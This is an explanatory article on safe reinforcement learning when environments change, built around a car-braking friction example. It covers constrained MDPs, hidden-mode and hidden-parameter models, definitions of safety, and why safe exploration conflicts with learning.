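# Safe adaptation to changing environments in reinforcement learning

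## Reinforcement learning, constraints and changing conditions

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns to make a sequence of decisions by trying actions and receiving a numerical score, or *reward*, for their results. The program, called the *agent*, observes the *state* of its environment and chooses an *action*. The environment then moves to a new state and returns a reward, and the agent chooses again. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms for Dynamically Varying Environments* (Padakandla, 2020) gives a traffic junction as one example, in which the state is the number of vehicles in each lane and the action is the length of the green light for each lane. A suitable reward would fall as the queues grow. Nobody tells the agent which length was correct, so it has to learn from the rewards which lengths work well.

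The agent's *policy*, usually written $\pi$, is the rule it uses to choose an action from what it observes. The environment's *dynamics*, written $P$, are the probabilities of each possible next state, given the present state and action. States, actions, rewards and dynamics together form a *Markov decision process* (MDP), the standard mathematical model of the problem. "Markov" refers to the assumption that what happens next depends only on the present state and action, not on earlier history.

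An action that brings a high reward now may lead to low rewards later, so reinforcement learning scores a policy by the sum of its future rewards. Later rewards usually count for less. A *discount factor* $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, gives a reward $t$ steps ahead the weight $\gamma^t$. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward 100 steps away counts for about 0.37 of an immediate one. Discounting also keeps an endless sum finite. For example, a reward of 1 at every step adds up to $1/(1-\gamma)$, which is 100 when $\gamma = 0.99$.

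### Adding a limit on harm

A high score does not make a policy safe. If the reward depends only on journey time, a driving agent will learn to drive fast. The designer could subtract a penalty for every accident, but would then have to fix an exchange rate between minutes and accidents in advance, and the agent would accept accidents wherever that rate made them worthwhile. A *constrained Markov decision process* (CMDP) keeps the two quantities apart. It adds a cost $c_t$ at each step, for example 1 for a collision and 0 otherwise, and a limit $d$ on the total:

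$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t r_t\right]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t c_t\right]\le d$$

In words, the agent should find the policy with the greatest expected discounted reward among those whose expected discounted cost is at most $d$. The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ denotes an average over the possible random outcomes. A problem can have several costs, each with its own limit. In *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs*, Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues (2025) treat this as the standard formulation of safe reinforcement learning and assume that at least one policy meets every limit.

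*Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (Altman, 1999) describes a single controller with several objectives, such as short delays, few losses and high throughput. The engineer optimises one objective and keeps the others within bounds. The framework was not originally developed to prevent accidents, but it extends naturally to safety. Two details of the formula need care, however.

The constraint limits average cost, so a policy can satisfy it even if some individual runs go badly. This makes it a soft constraint; a hard constraint must hold at every step. Discounting applies to harm as well as to reward, so with $\gamma = 0.99$, a collision 500 steps ahead adds less than 1% of its cost to the total. Many benchmark tasks set the limit as a plain sum over one episode (a single run of the task from start to finish), so *Accelerating Safe Reinforcement Learning with Massive Parallelism* (2026)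 requires the limit and the cost to be on the same scale. If an agent incurs one unit of cost every 100 steps, the plain sum over a 1,000-step episode is 10, whereas the discounted sum over an endless run is about 1. Anyone who copied the limit of 10 into the discounted formula would permit about ten times as much harm as intended.

### Learning, simulation and deployment

Learning algorithms are either model-based or model-free. Padakandla defines model-based algorithms as those that estimate the dynamics and rewards from experience and derive a policy from the estimates. Model-free algorithms directly improve the policy or a prediction of its future rewards. For example, a model-based driving agent might learn how many metres the car needs to stop, while a model-free agent would learn only that braking late tends to have bad results. Because the model-free agent doesn't represent the stopping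 distance separately, it could be harder to correct when that distance changes.

An agent learning by trial and error has to make mistakes, often many. Much of the training for physical systems therefore takes place in a simulator, a program that imitates the environment, where crashes do no damage. The simulator needs a value, or a range of values, for every physical quantity that matters, and what the agent learns depends on those values.

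During training, the agent's policy changes in response to experience. Deployment begins when the policy acts where its mistakes have real consequences. In the simplest arrangement, the designers freeze the policy at that point. An agent may also keep learning during deployment, in which case the actions it tries in order to learn can have real consequences too. Kushwaha and colleagues include both periods in their definition of safe reinforcement learning. Tomashevskiy (2026), in *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning Methods for Nonstationary Environments*, adds that a system in a changing environment should remain safe for its whole working life, including while it adjusts to a change.

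### A car that can see 40 metres

Consider a car on a straight, level road whose sensors reach 40 m ahead. An obstacle may appear at that distance, and the car must then stop before reaching it. How quickly it can stop depends on the friction coefficient $\mu$ between tyre and road. Full braking slows the car by at most $\mu g$ metres per second in each second, where $g = 9.81$ is the acceleration due to gravity. From a speed $v$, the braking distance is $v^2/(2\mu g)$. Setting this distance equal to 40 m gives the highest safe speed:

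$$v_{\max}=\sqrt{2\times\mu\times 9.81\times 40}$$

On a dry road with $\mu = 0.8$ the result is 25.1 m/s, or about 90 km/h. On a slippery road with $\mu = 0.3$ it is 15.3 m/s, or about 55 km/h. The calculation omits reaction time, which would lower both speeds.

A car that keeps driving at 25 m/s after the road turns slippery needs about 106 m to stop. After 40 m of full braking, it reaches the obstacle at nearly 20 m/s.

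Both friction values are rounded but realistic. *muSync-GS* (2026), a method for generating driving video with weather hazards, uses 0.82 for dry asphalt, 0.34 for a flooded road and 0.24 for snow. More precision would mean little here, because friction values from different countries are not directly comparable. Wallman and Åström, in *Friction measurement methods and the correlation between road friction and traffic safety*, report a strong correlation between friction and accident risk, but also that each country has its own instruments and methods.

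The car's sensors measure the distance to an obstacle, but they don't measure $\mu$ directly. According to *Mapping Tire-Road Friction Coefficients Along Driven Trajectories* (2026), friction can vary drastically with the weather, and estimating it from on-board sensors is a long-standing problem in vehicle engineering. The common methods infer it from signals such as acceleration and wheel speed. In this example, friction is what researchers call the *context*, a hidden quantity that distinguishes one version of the environment from another.

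### The same policy under different dynamics

Suppose the car's policy is to cruise at 25 m/s and brake fully as soon as an obstacle appears, which happens on one trip in 50. A collision has a cost of 1, the limit $d$ is 0.001 per trip, and trips are short enough to ignore discounting. On the dry road the car stops in 39.8 m, so it never collides and its expected cost is zero. If friction drops to 0.3 while the policy and limit stay the same, every obstacle leads to a collision. The expected cost rises to 0.02, twenty times the limit. The *violation*, the amount by which the cost exceeds its limit, is 0.019.

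The expected cost depends on the dynamics as well as the policy, because both affect which states the agent passes through. The usual notation tends to obscure this by writing the expected cost as a function of the policy alone. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the more explicit form $J_c(\pi, f)$, where $J_c$ is the expected cost, $\pi$ the policy and $f$ the function that gives the next state. The training result is that $J_c(\pi, f_{\text{dry}})$ is at most $d$. This implies nothing about $J_c(\pi, f_{\text{slippery}})$ unless one knows how far apart the two functions are and how sensitive the cost is to the difference.

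A low cost in training does not guarantee safety when conditions change, either. The car's cost on the dry road was zero, the lowest possible, and it stays at zero until friction falls to about 0.796. Below that value the car can no longer stop in time. Training also tends to produce policies with a small safety margin. If a faster trip earns more reward, the best dry-road policy drives as close to 25.1 m/s as it can, and a designer who looked only at reward and cost would have no reason to prefer a slower policy.

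Because a CMDP limits the average cost, an agent can also meet the limit with a policy that most passengers would probably not call safe. On the slippery road, it could satisfy the limit again by driving at 25 m/s on one trip in twenty, picked at random, and at 15 m/s on the others. Its expected cost would be 0.05 × 0.02 = 0.001, exactly what the limit permits. Such mixtures are normal solutions of a CMDP. *Constrained Discounted Dynamic Programming* proves, under general conditions, that an optimal policy may need to randomise, though with only a few extra actions.

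An agent may also have no immediate sign that anything has changed. In *Adjustment Speed as a Safety Constraint for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (Tomashevskiy, 2026), a simulated car merges into traffic whose density, speed and aggressiveness switch from time to time. The same action in the same state can then lead to a different next state, because the surrounding vehicles respond differently. An environment whose dynamics, rewards or costs change over time is called *non-stationary*. Most reinforcement-learning methods rest on the assumption that these stay fixed. Padakandla lists fixed dynamics and fixed rewards among the conditions under which the standard algorithms converge to the best policy.

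Kwon, Lamp and Feng (2026), in *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, measured how much a change in dynamics can affect policies that had met their safety limits. They used a simulator of diabetes treatment in which the agent recommends insulin doses and meals. Patients differ in how they absorb and respond to insulin, and the agent cannot observe these differences directly. The researchers trained policies with eight safe reinforcement-learning algorithms, using one simulated patient for each combination of age group and diabetes type. The targets included keeping blood glucose in the healthy range more than 80% of the time and keeping a clinical risk index below 5.

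Seven of the eight algorithms met both targets on average for the patients they were trained on. The eighth failed even on these patients, with 37% of the time in the healthy range. When the seven were tested on new patients without further learning, all of them missed both targets, and time in range fell by between 8 and 13 percentage points. Some of this decline may come from the longer runs, since test episodes lasted seven simulated days and training episodes only one. Even so, it is hard to treat the training results as evidence that the algorithms would be safe for a new patient.

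### What an agent can do after a change

Broadly, an agent has three options. It can stay cautious enough for every case, work out what has changed, or learn again.

A car that never exceeds 15.3 m/s is safe at both friction values, so it does not have to detect which one applies. On dry days, however, it drives almost 40% slower than it safely could. The speed limit also protects only against the cases the designer considered. On snow with $\mu = 0.24$, the same car needs 50 m to stop.

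If the car could work out what has changed, it could drive fast on dry roads and slowly on slippery ones. It might, for instance, estimate friction from how it has recently responded to the brakes. But it has to gather this evidence before it reaches an obstacle, and a wrong estimate may be worse than none if it leads the car to speed up.

Relearning requires the least prior knowledge, because the agent continues to improve its policy under the new conditions. Without further precautions, however, it will have some collisions while it learns. *Meta-learning* aims to shorten this process by training the agent beforehand on many related tasks, such as driving on different surfaces, so that it can learn a new one from little data.

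These options can be combined, and with the last two the agent keeps following the old policy for a time. Tomashevskiy argues in the paper on adjustment speed that failures often come from this delay, in agents that would have adapted given more time. At 25 m/s, the car covers its sight distance in 1.6 seconds.

Two devices can protect the agent in the meantime. A *safety filter*, or shield, checks each proposed action before the agent carries it out and replaces any action that fails the check. A *fallback policy* is a cautious policy, known beforehand to be safe, that takes over while the agent is uncertain. In Tomashevskiy's merging car, the filter replaces a rejected action with the one that has the lowest predicted risk, and if no available action passes, the car performs a conservative fallback action. Both devices also depend on knowledge of the environment. A filter that computes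 braking distances with $\mu = 0.8$ will approve 25 m/s on a slippery road, where full braking from that speed is no longer a safe fallback when the obstacle is 40 m away.

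## What can change and what staying safe means

To keep a safety filter or fallback policy working after a change, a designer has to decide beforehand which changes to prepare for and which outcomes count as safe. Researchers have formalised both in several ways, and the same series of events can be safe under one definition but not another.

### Kinds of change

Run and Ding (2026), in *In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity*, classify changing environments by what changes, how the change unfolds over time and how directly the agent can observe it. When a road becomes slippery, the dynamics change, and a car that has to infer this from its own braking has only indirect evidence. A new speed limit on a roadside sign changes the constraint, and the car can observe it directly. An agent may adapt to the new limit only because it can read the sign, so its success is little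 evidence of how it would handle the slippery road.

In slow drift, the environment changes only slightly from one moment to the next. For example, a car's tyres wear down over thousands of kilometres, and its braking distance on wet roads gradually grows. *Non-Stationary Markov Decision Processes, a Worst-Case Approach using Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Lecarpentier and Rachelson, 2019) gives the example of a glider that plans its path through a changing atmosphere.

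An abrupt change leaves the agent no time to track it. When the car drives from dry asphalt onto an icy bridge, its old experience becomes misleading within a second. Padakandla describes such changes with a sequence of *changepoints* $T_1, T_2, \dots$ at which one set of dynamics replaces another. Between changepoints, the environment is an ordinary MDP.

Some conditions recur. *An Environment Model for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning*, by Choi, Yeung and Zhang, gives the example of a lift in an office building where traffic has a morning rush, an evening rush and quiet periods. The controller cannot observe which period it is in and has to infer it from the calls it receives. If it only tracks the latest conditions, it will have to relearn the morning rush every day.

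The agent can also cause the change. Repeated hard braking heats a car's brakes, and overheated brakes lose force, so a policy that always brakes late may lengthen its own stopping distance. Tomashevskiy calls this *active* non-stationarity and calls change from outside *passive*. Padakandla points to a related case in which several agents learn at once and each alters the environment the others face. Testing is harder here because a policy that is safe in the current environment may change that environment by acting in it.

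### Four models of a changing environment

Much of this change would disappear if the agent could observe more. If the car's state included brake temperature and road friction, its dynamics would be fixed again. The formal models differ mainly in what they assume about the missing information. Some assumption is necessary because, according to Choi and colleagues, learning is impossible when the changes follow no regularity.

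Choi and colleagues' *hidden-mode MDP* suits recurring conditions. It has a finite set of modes, which share the same states and actions but have their own dynamics and rewards. At each step the environment passes from mode $m$ to mode $n$ with a fixed probability $X_{mn}$, and the agent sees the state but not the mode. With $M$ modes, $N$ states and $K$ actions, the model has $N^2MK+M^2$ probabilities to learn, compared with $M^2N^2K$ for the *partially observable MDP*, the general model for hidden information. They test it on a stretch of road where traffic from both directions shares one lane. This problem has 3 modes, 8 states and 2 actions, which gives 393 probabilities instead of 1,152. However, the designer has to know the number of modes, and the agent's actions must not affect which mode comes next.

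Doshi-Velez and Konidaris (2013), in *Hidden Parameter Markov Decision Processes*, replace the list of modes with one or more numbers $\theta$ that describe, for example, the length of a bat, the amount of liquid in a cup or the handling of an unfamiliar car. The dynamics become $T(s' \mid s, a, \theta)$. Each task starts with a randomly drawn value of $\theta$, which stays fixed until the task ends, and the agent knows when a new task begins. This *hidden-parameter MDP* fits a driver who collects a different rental car every Monday, but not one whose road freezes halfway through a journey. *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* (2025) extends the model by letting the hidden parameter change during an episode. How it changes can depend on the agents' actions, so the model can also represent change that the agents cause.

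In the original version, the value for one task carries no information about the next. Weather is rarely like that. The *dynamic-parameter MDP*, which Xie, Harrison and Finn (2020), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning amidst Lifelong Non-Stationarity*, introduced, therefore gives the hidden parameter $z$ a transition rule of its own:

$$z^{i+1}\sim p_z(\,\cdot\mid z^{i})$$

Here $i$ is the episode number. An agent that learns $p_z$ can predict the next conditions before it meets them. But $z$ stays fixed within an episode, so the model cannot represent the car reaching the ice partway through one.

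Lecarpentier and Rachelson do without a hidden parameter. In their *non-stationary MDP* the dynamics $p_t$ depend directly on time, and a constant $L_p$ limits how fast they can move:

$$W_1\big(p_t(\cdot\mid s,a),\,p_{t'}(\cdot\mid s,a)\big)\le L_p\,|t-t'|$$

The left-hand side is the *Wasserstein distance*, the smallest average distance that probability must be moved to turn one distribution into the other. A bound of this form is a *Lipschitz* condition, and a similar one applies to the rewards. The agent knows the present dynamics but not the future ones, so it plans for the worst evolution that the bound permits.

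With such a bound, the car can calculate a safe speed from its last friction measurement and the time since then. As a simplified example, suppose friction never falls by more than 0.02 per minute and the car measured 0.8 ten minutes ago. Friction is now at least 0.6, so 21.7 m/s is safe if the car can see 40 m ahead. After 25 minutes without a new measurement, the guaranteed friction is 0.3 and the safe speed is 15.3 m/s. If the car meets a patch of ice, friction falls faster than the bound allows, so the calculated speed is no longer guaranteed to be safe.

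This dependence on prior knowledge is common. According to *Lipschitzness Is All You Need To Tame Off-policy Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2020), theoretical methods need to know in advance the number of switches if change is abrupt, or an upper limit on the variation if it is gradual. A car manufacturer, for example, would probably struggle to provide either figure for a winter's driving.

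### Five meanings of "safe"

In the car example, we call a second of driving *unsafe* if, at any point in that second, the car would need more than 40 m to stop. A designer could then require any of the following:

| Meaning of "safe" | Formal condition | Example for the car |
|---|---|---|
| Limited expected cost | $\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t c_t\right]\le d$ | At most two unsafe seconds per trip on average |
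| Limited probability of a bad event | $\mathbb{P}(\text{some } s_t \text{ is unsafe})\le\delta$ | At most 1% of trips contain an unsafe second |
| Hard limit at each step | $\mathbb{P}(c_t\le \xi)=1$ for every $t$ | No trip contains an unsafe second |
| No worse than a trusted baseline | $J(\pi_{\text{new}})\ge J(\pi_{\text{base}})$ | The new policy scores at least as well as a known cautious one |
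| Return to safety within a set time | Cost is back within its limit at most $k$ steps after a change | The car can again stop within 40 m after five seconds |

Here $\delta$ is the permitted probability, $\xi$ the limit on the cost of a single step, and $J$ the expected reward.

Expected cost and probability are easy to confuse, partly because they sometimes coincide. If the only cost is one possible collision per trip, the expected cost equals the probability of a collision. But limits on the two are not equivalent in general, as Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026) note in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*. Suppose one trip in 1,000 contains 200 unsafe seconds and the others contain none. The probability of a bad trip is 0.001, but the expected number of unsafe seconds per trip is 0.2. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi,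 Shen and Sui, 2024) gives an inequality by which the probability of entering an unsafe state at least once cannot exceed the expected number of unsafe steps. Keeping the expected number below 0.01 therefore also keeps the probability below 0.01, and usually well below it.

A probability of staying safe must also be defined over a period of time. If each second of a 1,000-second trip has an independent 0.1% chance of being unsafe, 99.9% of seconds are safe on average, but about 63% of trips contain at least one unsafe second. *Safe Policies for Reinforcement Learning via Primal-Dual Methods* (2019) makes the general point that meeting a probability limit on average over time is necessary but not sufficient for safety over the whole run.

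A limit on an average can permit bad runs even when the environment doesn't change, as with the car that sped on one trip in twenty. *Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints* (2021) gives a small example in which an agent can repeatedly move left, gaining one unit of reward and one of damage each time, or move right and stop. With a strict limit of 5 on total damage, the best policy goes left five times and then right, so the damage is always 5. With a limit of 5 on *expected* damage, the best policy goes left with probability 5/6 at every step. It earns the same reward on average, but about 17% of runs have no damage and 13% have more than 10 units.

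The baseline comparison differs in that it can ignore cost. Tomashevskiy observes that some researchers call a policy safe if it improves performance, which leaves out any harm that the reward does not measure. The comparison is also only as good as the baseline. On the slippery road, a policy that scores no worse than driving at 25 m/s is not necessarily safe in the ordinary sense.

### What an average can conceal

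Consider 1,000 episodes with a cost limit of 25. Fifty of them follow a change and cost 300 each, while the other 950 cost 5 each. The mean is

$$\frac{50\times 300+950\times 5}{1000}=19.75$$

The average constraint holds. Yet fifty episodes exceed the limit twelvefold, and together they account for 76% of the total cost.

Whether an agent meets a limit on the overall average also depends on how often the environment happens to change. With 67 changes in 1,000 episodes, the mean would be 24.8 and the agent would pass, but with 68 the mean would be just over 25 and it would fail. The agent would respond to each change in exactly the same way in both cases.

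Whether the original 1,000 episodes count as safe depends on the definition. They do if up to 10% of episodes may exceed the limit, but not if only 1% may. If the limit on cost applies to every episode, the agent violates it fifty times. If each change affects only one episode, the agent meets a requirement to be back within the limit by the second episode. Comparing the agent with a baseline would require knowing what the baseline would have done after the same fifty changes.

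Run and Ding make a similar point about reward. Two agents can have almost the same average reward even if one recovers immediately after each change and the other fails badly, then makes up for it before the next change. A simple remedy is to report a separate average for the episodes that follow a change. Here that average is 300, which is clearly different from 25.

### During adaptation or only after it

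A hard limit is the most difficult to keep while the agent adapts. If the car enters the slippery road at 25 m/s and recognises the change instantly, full braking still takes 3.3 seconds and 66 m to slow it to 15.3 m/s, and until then it cannot stop within 40 m. Faster learning would not help, because the car can keep to the limit only if it was already driving slowly enough for the slippery road or had warning of it.

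*Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) sets out three formulations in which the safety constraint must hold *almost surely*, meaning with probability 1, even during training. According to Tomashevskiy, a hard limit in a changing environment requires knowledge of states and actions that remain safe for the system's whole lifetime. All but two of the methods in his survey offer only soft guarantees, and he describes even those two methods' constraints as probabilistic.

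Limits on expected cost or on probability leave more room. Mestres and colleagues analyse an algorithm that improves a policy in small updates and runs a batch of trial episodes before each one. If the first policy is safe, the violation stays below a small bound throughout training, with high probability. If the first policy is unsafe, the violation only shrinks towards that bound:

$$V_t\le \Pi_t V_0+\bar c$$

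$V_0$ is the initial violation, $\Pi_t$ is a factor that falls with every update, and $\bar c$ is an allowance for errors in the estimates. An agent is often in the second situation just after its environment changes, because its old policy has become an unsafe starting point.

The car's violation on the slippery road was 0.019. If $\Pi_t$ falls by 5% at each update, it takes 45 updates to reduce this part of the bound to a tenth. The number of trial episodes is a bigger obstacle, because the proof requires about 12 million trips for a single update to bring the sampling error down to 0.001, the car's entire collision limit, with 99% confidence. The algorithm may need far fewer in practice because the bound is conservative. Even so, the guarantee is suited to a simulator, where the road stays the same during the updates and collisions are harmless.

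An agent can stay no worse than a trusted baseline during adaptation by following the baseline until it has good evidence that another policy is better. A deadline for returning to safety allows some harm before it passes. It also needs a limit on that harm, since five seconds of unsafe driving can cause a fatal crash.

### When the limit itself changes

In the examples so far, the dynamics changed but the limit stayed the same. Tomashevskiy considers a car with a speed limit of 40 miles per hour, chosen under test conditions. That limit may be dangerously low on a motorway and dangerously high off-road or in snow, so an agent could obey it perfectly and still be unsafe.

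Wachi and colleagues include a formulation that replaces the fixed limit $\xi$ with a sequence $\xi_t$, one value for each time step. They mention a speed limit that changes during a drive as a possible use. The formula accepts any sequence, so someone still has to supply the right one.

If a designer limits a car to 25 m/s on a dry road because it must be able to stop within 40 m, the real requirement is the stopping distance, which does not change with the road. The speed limit is a substitute that works only at a friction coefficient of 0.8. The designer can instead constrain the stopping distance and let the car calculate its speed limit from its latest estimate of friction. Tomashevskiy recommends such context-dependent constraints.

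The estimate then becomes part of the constraint, and its errors are hard to see. If the car estimates friction at 0.5 when it is really 0.3, it will calculate a speed limit of 19.8 m/s. It needs 67 m to stop from that speed, but its records will show no violation because it kept to that limit.

A limit may also change while the road stays the same. A council can introduce a limit of 30 km/h outside a school, although a car could stop from a much higher speed. A doctor may set a narrower blood-glucose range for a patient who becomes pregnant. The agent can't discover the new limit by measuring friction or glucose. Whoever has authority over the risk sets it, so the agent has to learn it from a sign, a map or an instruction.

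Experience may not reveal the change either. Suppose the permitted cost per episode falls from 25 to 10 and the agent's policy costs 15. The agent still observes a cost of 15, even though its policy is no longer acceptable. If the *cost function* changes instead, so that driving at 15 m/s past a school now incurs a cost, the agent can notice the difference, but only after doing what people wanted to prevent.

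It therefore seems reasonable to treat tightening a safety limit differently from loosening it. A car that suspects ice can lower its own speed limit at little risk. It should need stronger evidence to raise the limit, and if the limit reflects a decision about acceptable risk, it should also need permission from the people who set it.

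## Why exploration and safety conflict

A car can get some of the evidence it needs before raising its speed limit only by driving fast or braking hard, which is dangerous if the road is slippery. Trying actions to learn from them is called *exploration*. In *safe exploration*, every policy the agent tries while learning must meet the constraints, not only the final one.

### The argument

The conflict follows from two premises:

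1. After a change, the agent cannot tell which of several environments it is in.
2. Every action that would tell them apart is unsafe in at least one of them.
3. Therefore, the agent cannot both find out which environment it is in and be certain of staying safe.

If the second premise is true, any action that is safe in all the environments has the same results in all of them. An agent that takes only such actions can collect data forever without learning which environment it is in.

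Suppose the road is either dry ($\mu = 0.8$) or slippery ($\mu = 0.3$), and on every trip an obstacle appears 40 m ahead. The car can drive *slowly*, at 15 m/s, and brake at 0.29 g, which stops it in just under 40 m, or it can drive *fast*, at 25 m/s, and brake fully. A slow trip looks the same on both roads because the tyres can supply 0.29 g on either. A fast trip ends safely on the dry road but in a collision on the slippery one.

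Now take any learning algorithm, including one that makes random choices. Let $q$ be the probability that it ever chooses a fast trip if the road is dry. Until its first fast trip, it has seen only slow trips, which give it the same data on both roads. It must therefore choose a fast trip with the same probability $q$ if the road is slippery, so

$$\mathbb{P}(\text{learns the road is dry}\mid\text{dry})=\mathbb{P}(\text{collides}\mid\text{slippery})=q$$

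Guaranteeing safety requires $q = 0$, so the car never learns that the road is dry. A better algorithm would not help, because the car never collects the data it would need. If we accept a 1% chance of a collision when the road is slippery, the car has only a 1% chance of discovering that a dry road is dry.

*Learning When Not to Learn* (Liaw and Plaut, 2025) proves a similar result about *regret*, the reward an agent loses compared with the best safe policy. In each of $T$ rounds, the agent either follows an existing policy, which earns at most 1 but can lose any amount, or abstains, which earns 0 and reveals nothing about what the policy would have earned. The policy works well in familiar situations, but every round presents a very unfamiliar one, where the policy earns 1 in one possible environment and loses $T-1$ in the other. If $T = 1{,}000$ and both environments are equally likely,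 following the policy once loses about 500 on average, while always abstaining forgoes an average of 500. The regret therefore grows in proportion to $T$ whatever the agent does.

In practice, agents under hard limits often learn to do very little. *HASARD* (2025), a benchmark in which agents play video-game tasks from images, includes versions where the first violation ends the episode. Two safe reinforcement-learning algorithms became so cautious in these versions that they earned almost no reward. Better policies may still exist under these limits, and *HASARD* suggests that agents could find them if the cost limit fell gradually to zero during training.

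### What gentle braking reveals

If a car brakes at 0.2 g and slows down as expected, it learns that $\mu$ is at least 0.2. It would have had the same result on dry asphalt, a flooded road or snow. To justify a higher speed, it has to brake harder:

| Braking that succeeds | What the car learns | Highest speed this justifies with 40 m of sight |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 g | $\mu\ge 0.2$ | 12.5 m/s |
| 0.4 g | $\mu\ge 0.4$ | 17.7 m/s |
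| 0.6 g | $\mu\ge 0.6$ | 21.7 m/s |
| 0.8 g | $\mu\ge 0.8$ | 25.1 m/s |

The car must brake at almost 0.8 g to learn that the road is good enough for 25 m/s. On a slippery bend, braking this hard could send the car off the road, because the tyres use the same grip to turn and to slow down.

The example leaves out tyre slip. A braking wheel turns slightly more slowly than a freely rolling wheel would at the same car speed, even when the tyre is far from skidding, and the amount of slip gives some indication of friction. Gentle braking is therefore a little more informative in practice than it is in the table.

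### Ways out

A designer can avoid this conclusion by making one of the premises false or by no longer requiring certainty, but each option depends on an assumption of its own.

**Prior knowledge.** If the car knows that the road is dry, the first premise is false. Partial knowledge can also help. *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration* (Yang, Zheng and Li, 2026) describes safe exploration as "almost impossible" without any model of the environment. In its method, the agent has a set of possible next states for each state and action. It may take an action only if every state in the set meets the constraint and offers another permitted action. This works if the real next state is always in the set. But a car whose model covers only friction values of 0.3 and above will allow speeds that are unsafe on snow.

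In a simulator, the car can safely learn how to drive on each kind of road, but not which kind it is on today, so a simulator alone doesn't invalidate the first premise. The simulator also has to resemble reality. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* allows the prior model to come from a simulator or old data, but requires that the model's error be bounded and that the model be accurate enough to certify at least one policy as safe.

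An agent can sometimes learn about its environment through harmless actions. On a straight, empty road, the car can brake fully from 12 m/s and measure its deceleration. Even with a friction coefficient of $\mu = 0.3$, it stops in about 25 m. The test relies on nobody being close behind, the car staying stable and the road ahead having the same grip as the tested stretch. In *Provably Efficient RL for Linear MDPs under Instantaneous Safety Constraints* (2025), the agent first samples random actions close to a known safe policy, on the assumption that these are safe too. In a linear model, such small variations can be enough to predict the effect of larger ones. Braking isn't linear in this sense, because braking at 0.25 g instead of 0.20 g doesn't show whether the car can reach 0.8 g.

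**Smooth outcomes.** The agent can extend its knowledge in small steps if similar actions have similar results. Suppose that raising the brake command by 0.05 g changes the car's actual deceleration by at most 0.05 g. If a command of 0.30 g has produced a deceleration of 0.30 g, a command of 0.35 g will produce at least 0.25 g. At 14 m/s that is just enough to stop within 40 m, so the trial is safe, and ten such steps take the car to 0.8 g. But if a small increase could lock the wheels and remove most of the car's braking, the car couldn't safely take even one step.

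Yang and colleagues prove that the permitted region can grow only under some assumption of this kind, because the agent collects data only inside the region and must use those data to rule out some outcomes outside it. Their algorithm alternates between finding the largest region that is safe under the current model and removing outcomes that contradict the data or the smoothness bound. The region never shrinks, but it can stop growing before it includes everything that is safe. The agent will probably also miss safe regions that lie beyond unsafe ones. The choice of bound matters too, since a bound that is too loose slows learning and one that is too tight can exclude the real outcome.

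Some results also put an upper bound on how long such exploration takes. *Safe and Near-Optimal Control with Online Dynamics Learning* (2025) proves that an agent that starts in a known safe set can learn the dynamics to a chosen accuracy in bounded time. Liaw and Plaut's algorithm relies on smoothness. It tries the existing policy only in fairly familiar situations and abstains elsewhere. Its average regret per round tends to zero if situations are independent draws from one fixed distribution. They acknowledge that real inputs may drift, which is the case that matters after the environment changes.

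An agent with a fallback policy can begin an informative action and stop before causing harm. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (2026) has the agent switch to a cautious policy at the latest point that still keeps it safe, and bounds the probability that it will need to switch. The cautious policy must work in every environment the agent might be in. For example, full braking can work from 15 m/s but fail from 25 m/s.

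**A small probability of harm.** The designer can accept both premises and give up certainty of avoiding harm. If only one road in 1,000 is slippery, a car that always tries a fast trip will collide on one road in 1,000. This is a much better trade-off than the one in the proof, but the designer has to know how common slippery roads are.

In other cases, the accepted risk comes from statistical error. *Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) guarantees with probability at least $1-T\delta$ that every policy the agent tries is safe, where $T$ is the number of updates. For a total risk of 1% over 1,000 updates, $\delta$ must be 0.00001. The algorithm keeps each update small enough to use at most half of the safety margin that can be established with confidence.

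### Keeping a way back

Much of the theory of exploration assumes that the agent can recover from any mistake. An MDP is *ergodic* if every state can be reached from every other state under some policy. Moldovan and Abbeel (2012) point out in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* that most physical systems are not ergodic. For example, no policy can return a crashed helicopter to flight.

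Their agent may explore only if it can probably return. It has a *belief* $\beta$, which assigns a probability to each possible version of the dynamics. At a random time $T$ someone recalls the agent from its current state $S_T$, and it switches to a return policy $\pi_r$. An exploration policy is safe if

$$\text{for some }\pi_r:\quad \mathbb{E}_{\beta}\big[\mathbb{P}(\text{the agent gets home from }S_T\text{ by following }\pi_r)\big]\ge 1-\delta$$

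where $\delta$ is the permitted probability of failing to return.

The same return policy has to work for every version of the dynamics. Moldovan and Abbeel give an example with two equally likely environments, each with a different way home. An agent that sets out knows that a way back exists, but not which route to take. If the wrong route is a dead end, the journey is unsafe.

Deciding whether any policy meets the condition is NP-hard, so no known algorithm can solve every large case in a reasonable time. Moldovan and Abbeel therefore use a stricter condition that is easier to check. They replace the belief with its average dynamics and subtract a penalty wherever the dynamics are uncertain. The agent first computes the best return policy, then the most informative exploration policy that keeps the probability of return high enough.

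The researchers tested the method in a simulation of a rover on a 2 km by 1 km area of Mars. The rover could descend slopes of up to 45 degrees but climb only 5, so it could easily enter a crater and be unable to leave. An ordinary explorer soon got stuck in a crater, after reducing the *entropy* (a standard measure of uncertainty) of its height map by 3,214 units. The safe explorer reduced it by 7,680 with a required return probability of 98%, and by 35,975 with 70%. With 100%, it could not explore at all. When the researchers used the average dynamics without the penalty, the rover did as badly as the ordinary explorer, even with a 98% requirement.

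In this case, safety and exploration partly align, because a stranded rover can't learn anything more. *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (2016) combines the same idea with statistical estimates of which states are safe.

However, returnability covers only part of what most people mean by safety. A car that hits a barrier but can still drive home meets the condition. Returnability can also be lost when the environment changes. If the road freezes after the car has accelerated to 25 m/s, the car can no longer slow to a safe speed within its sight distance.

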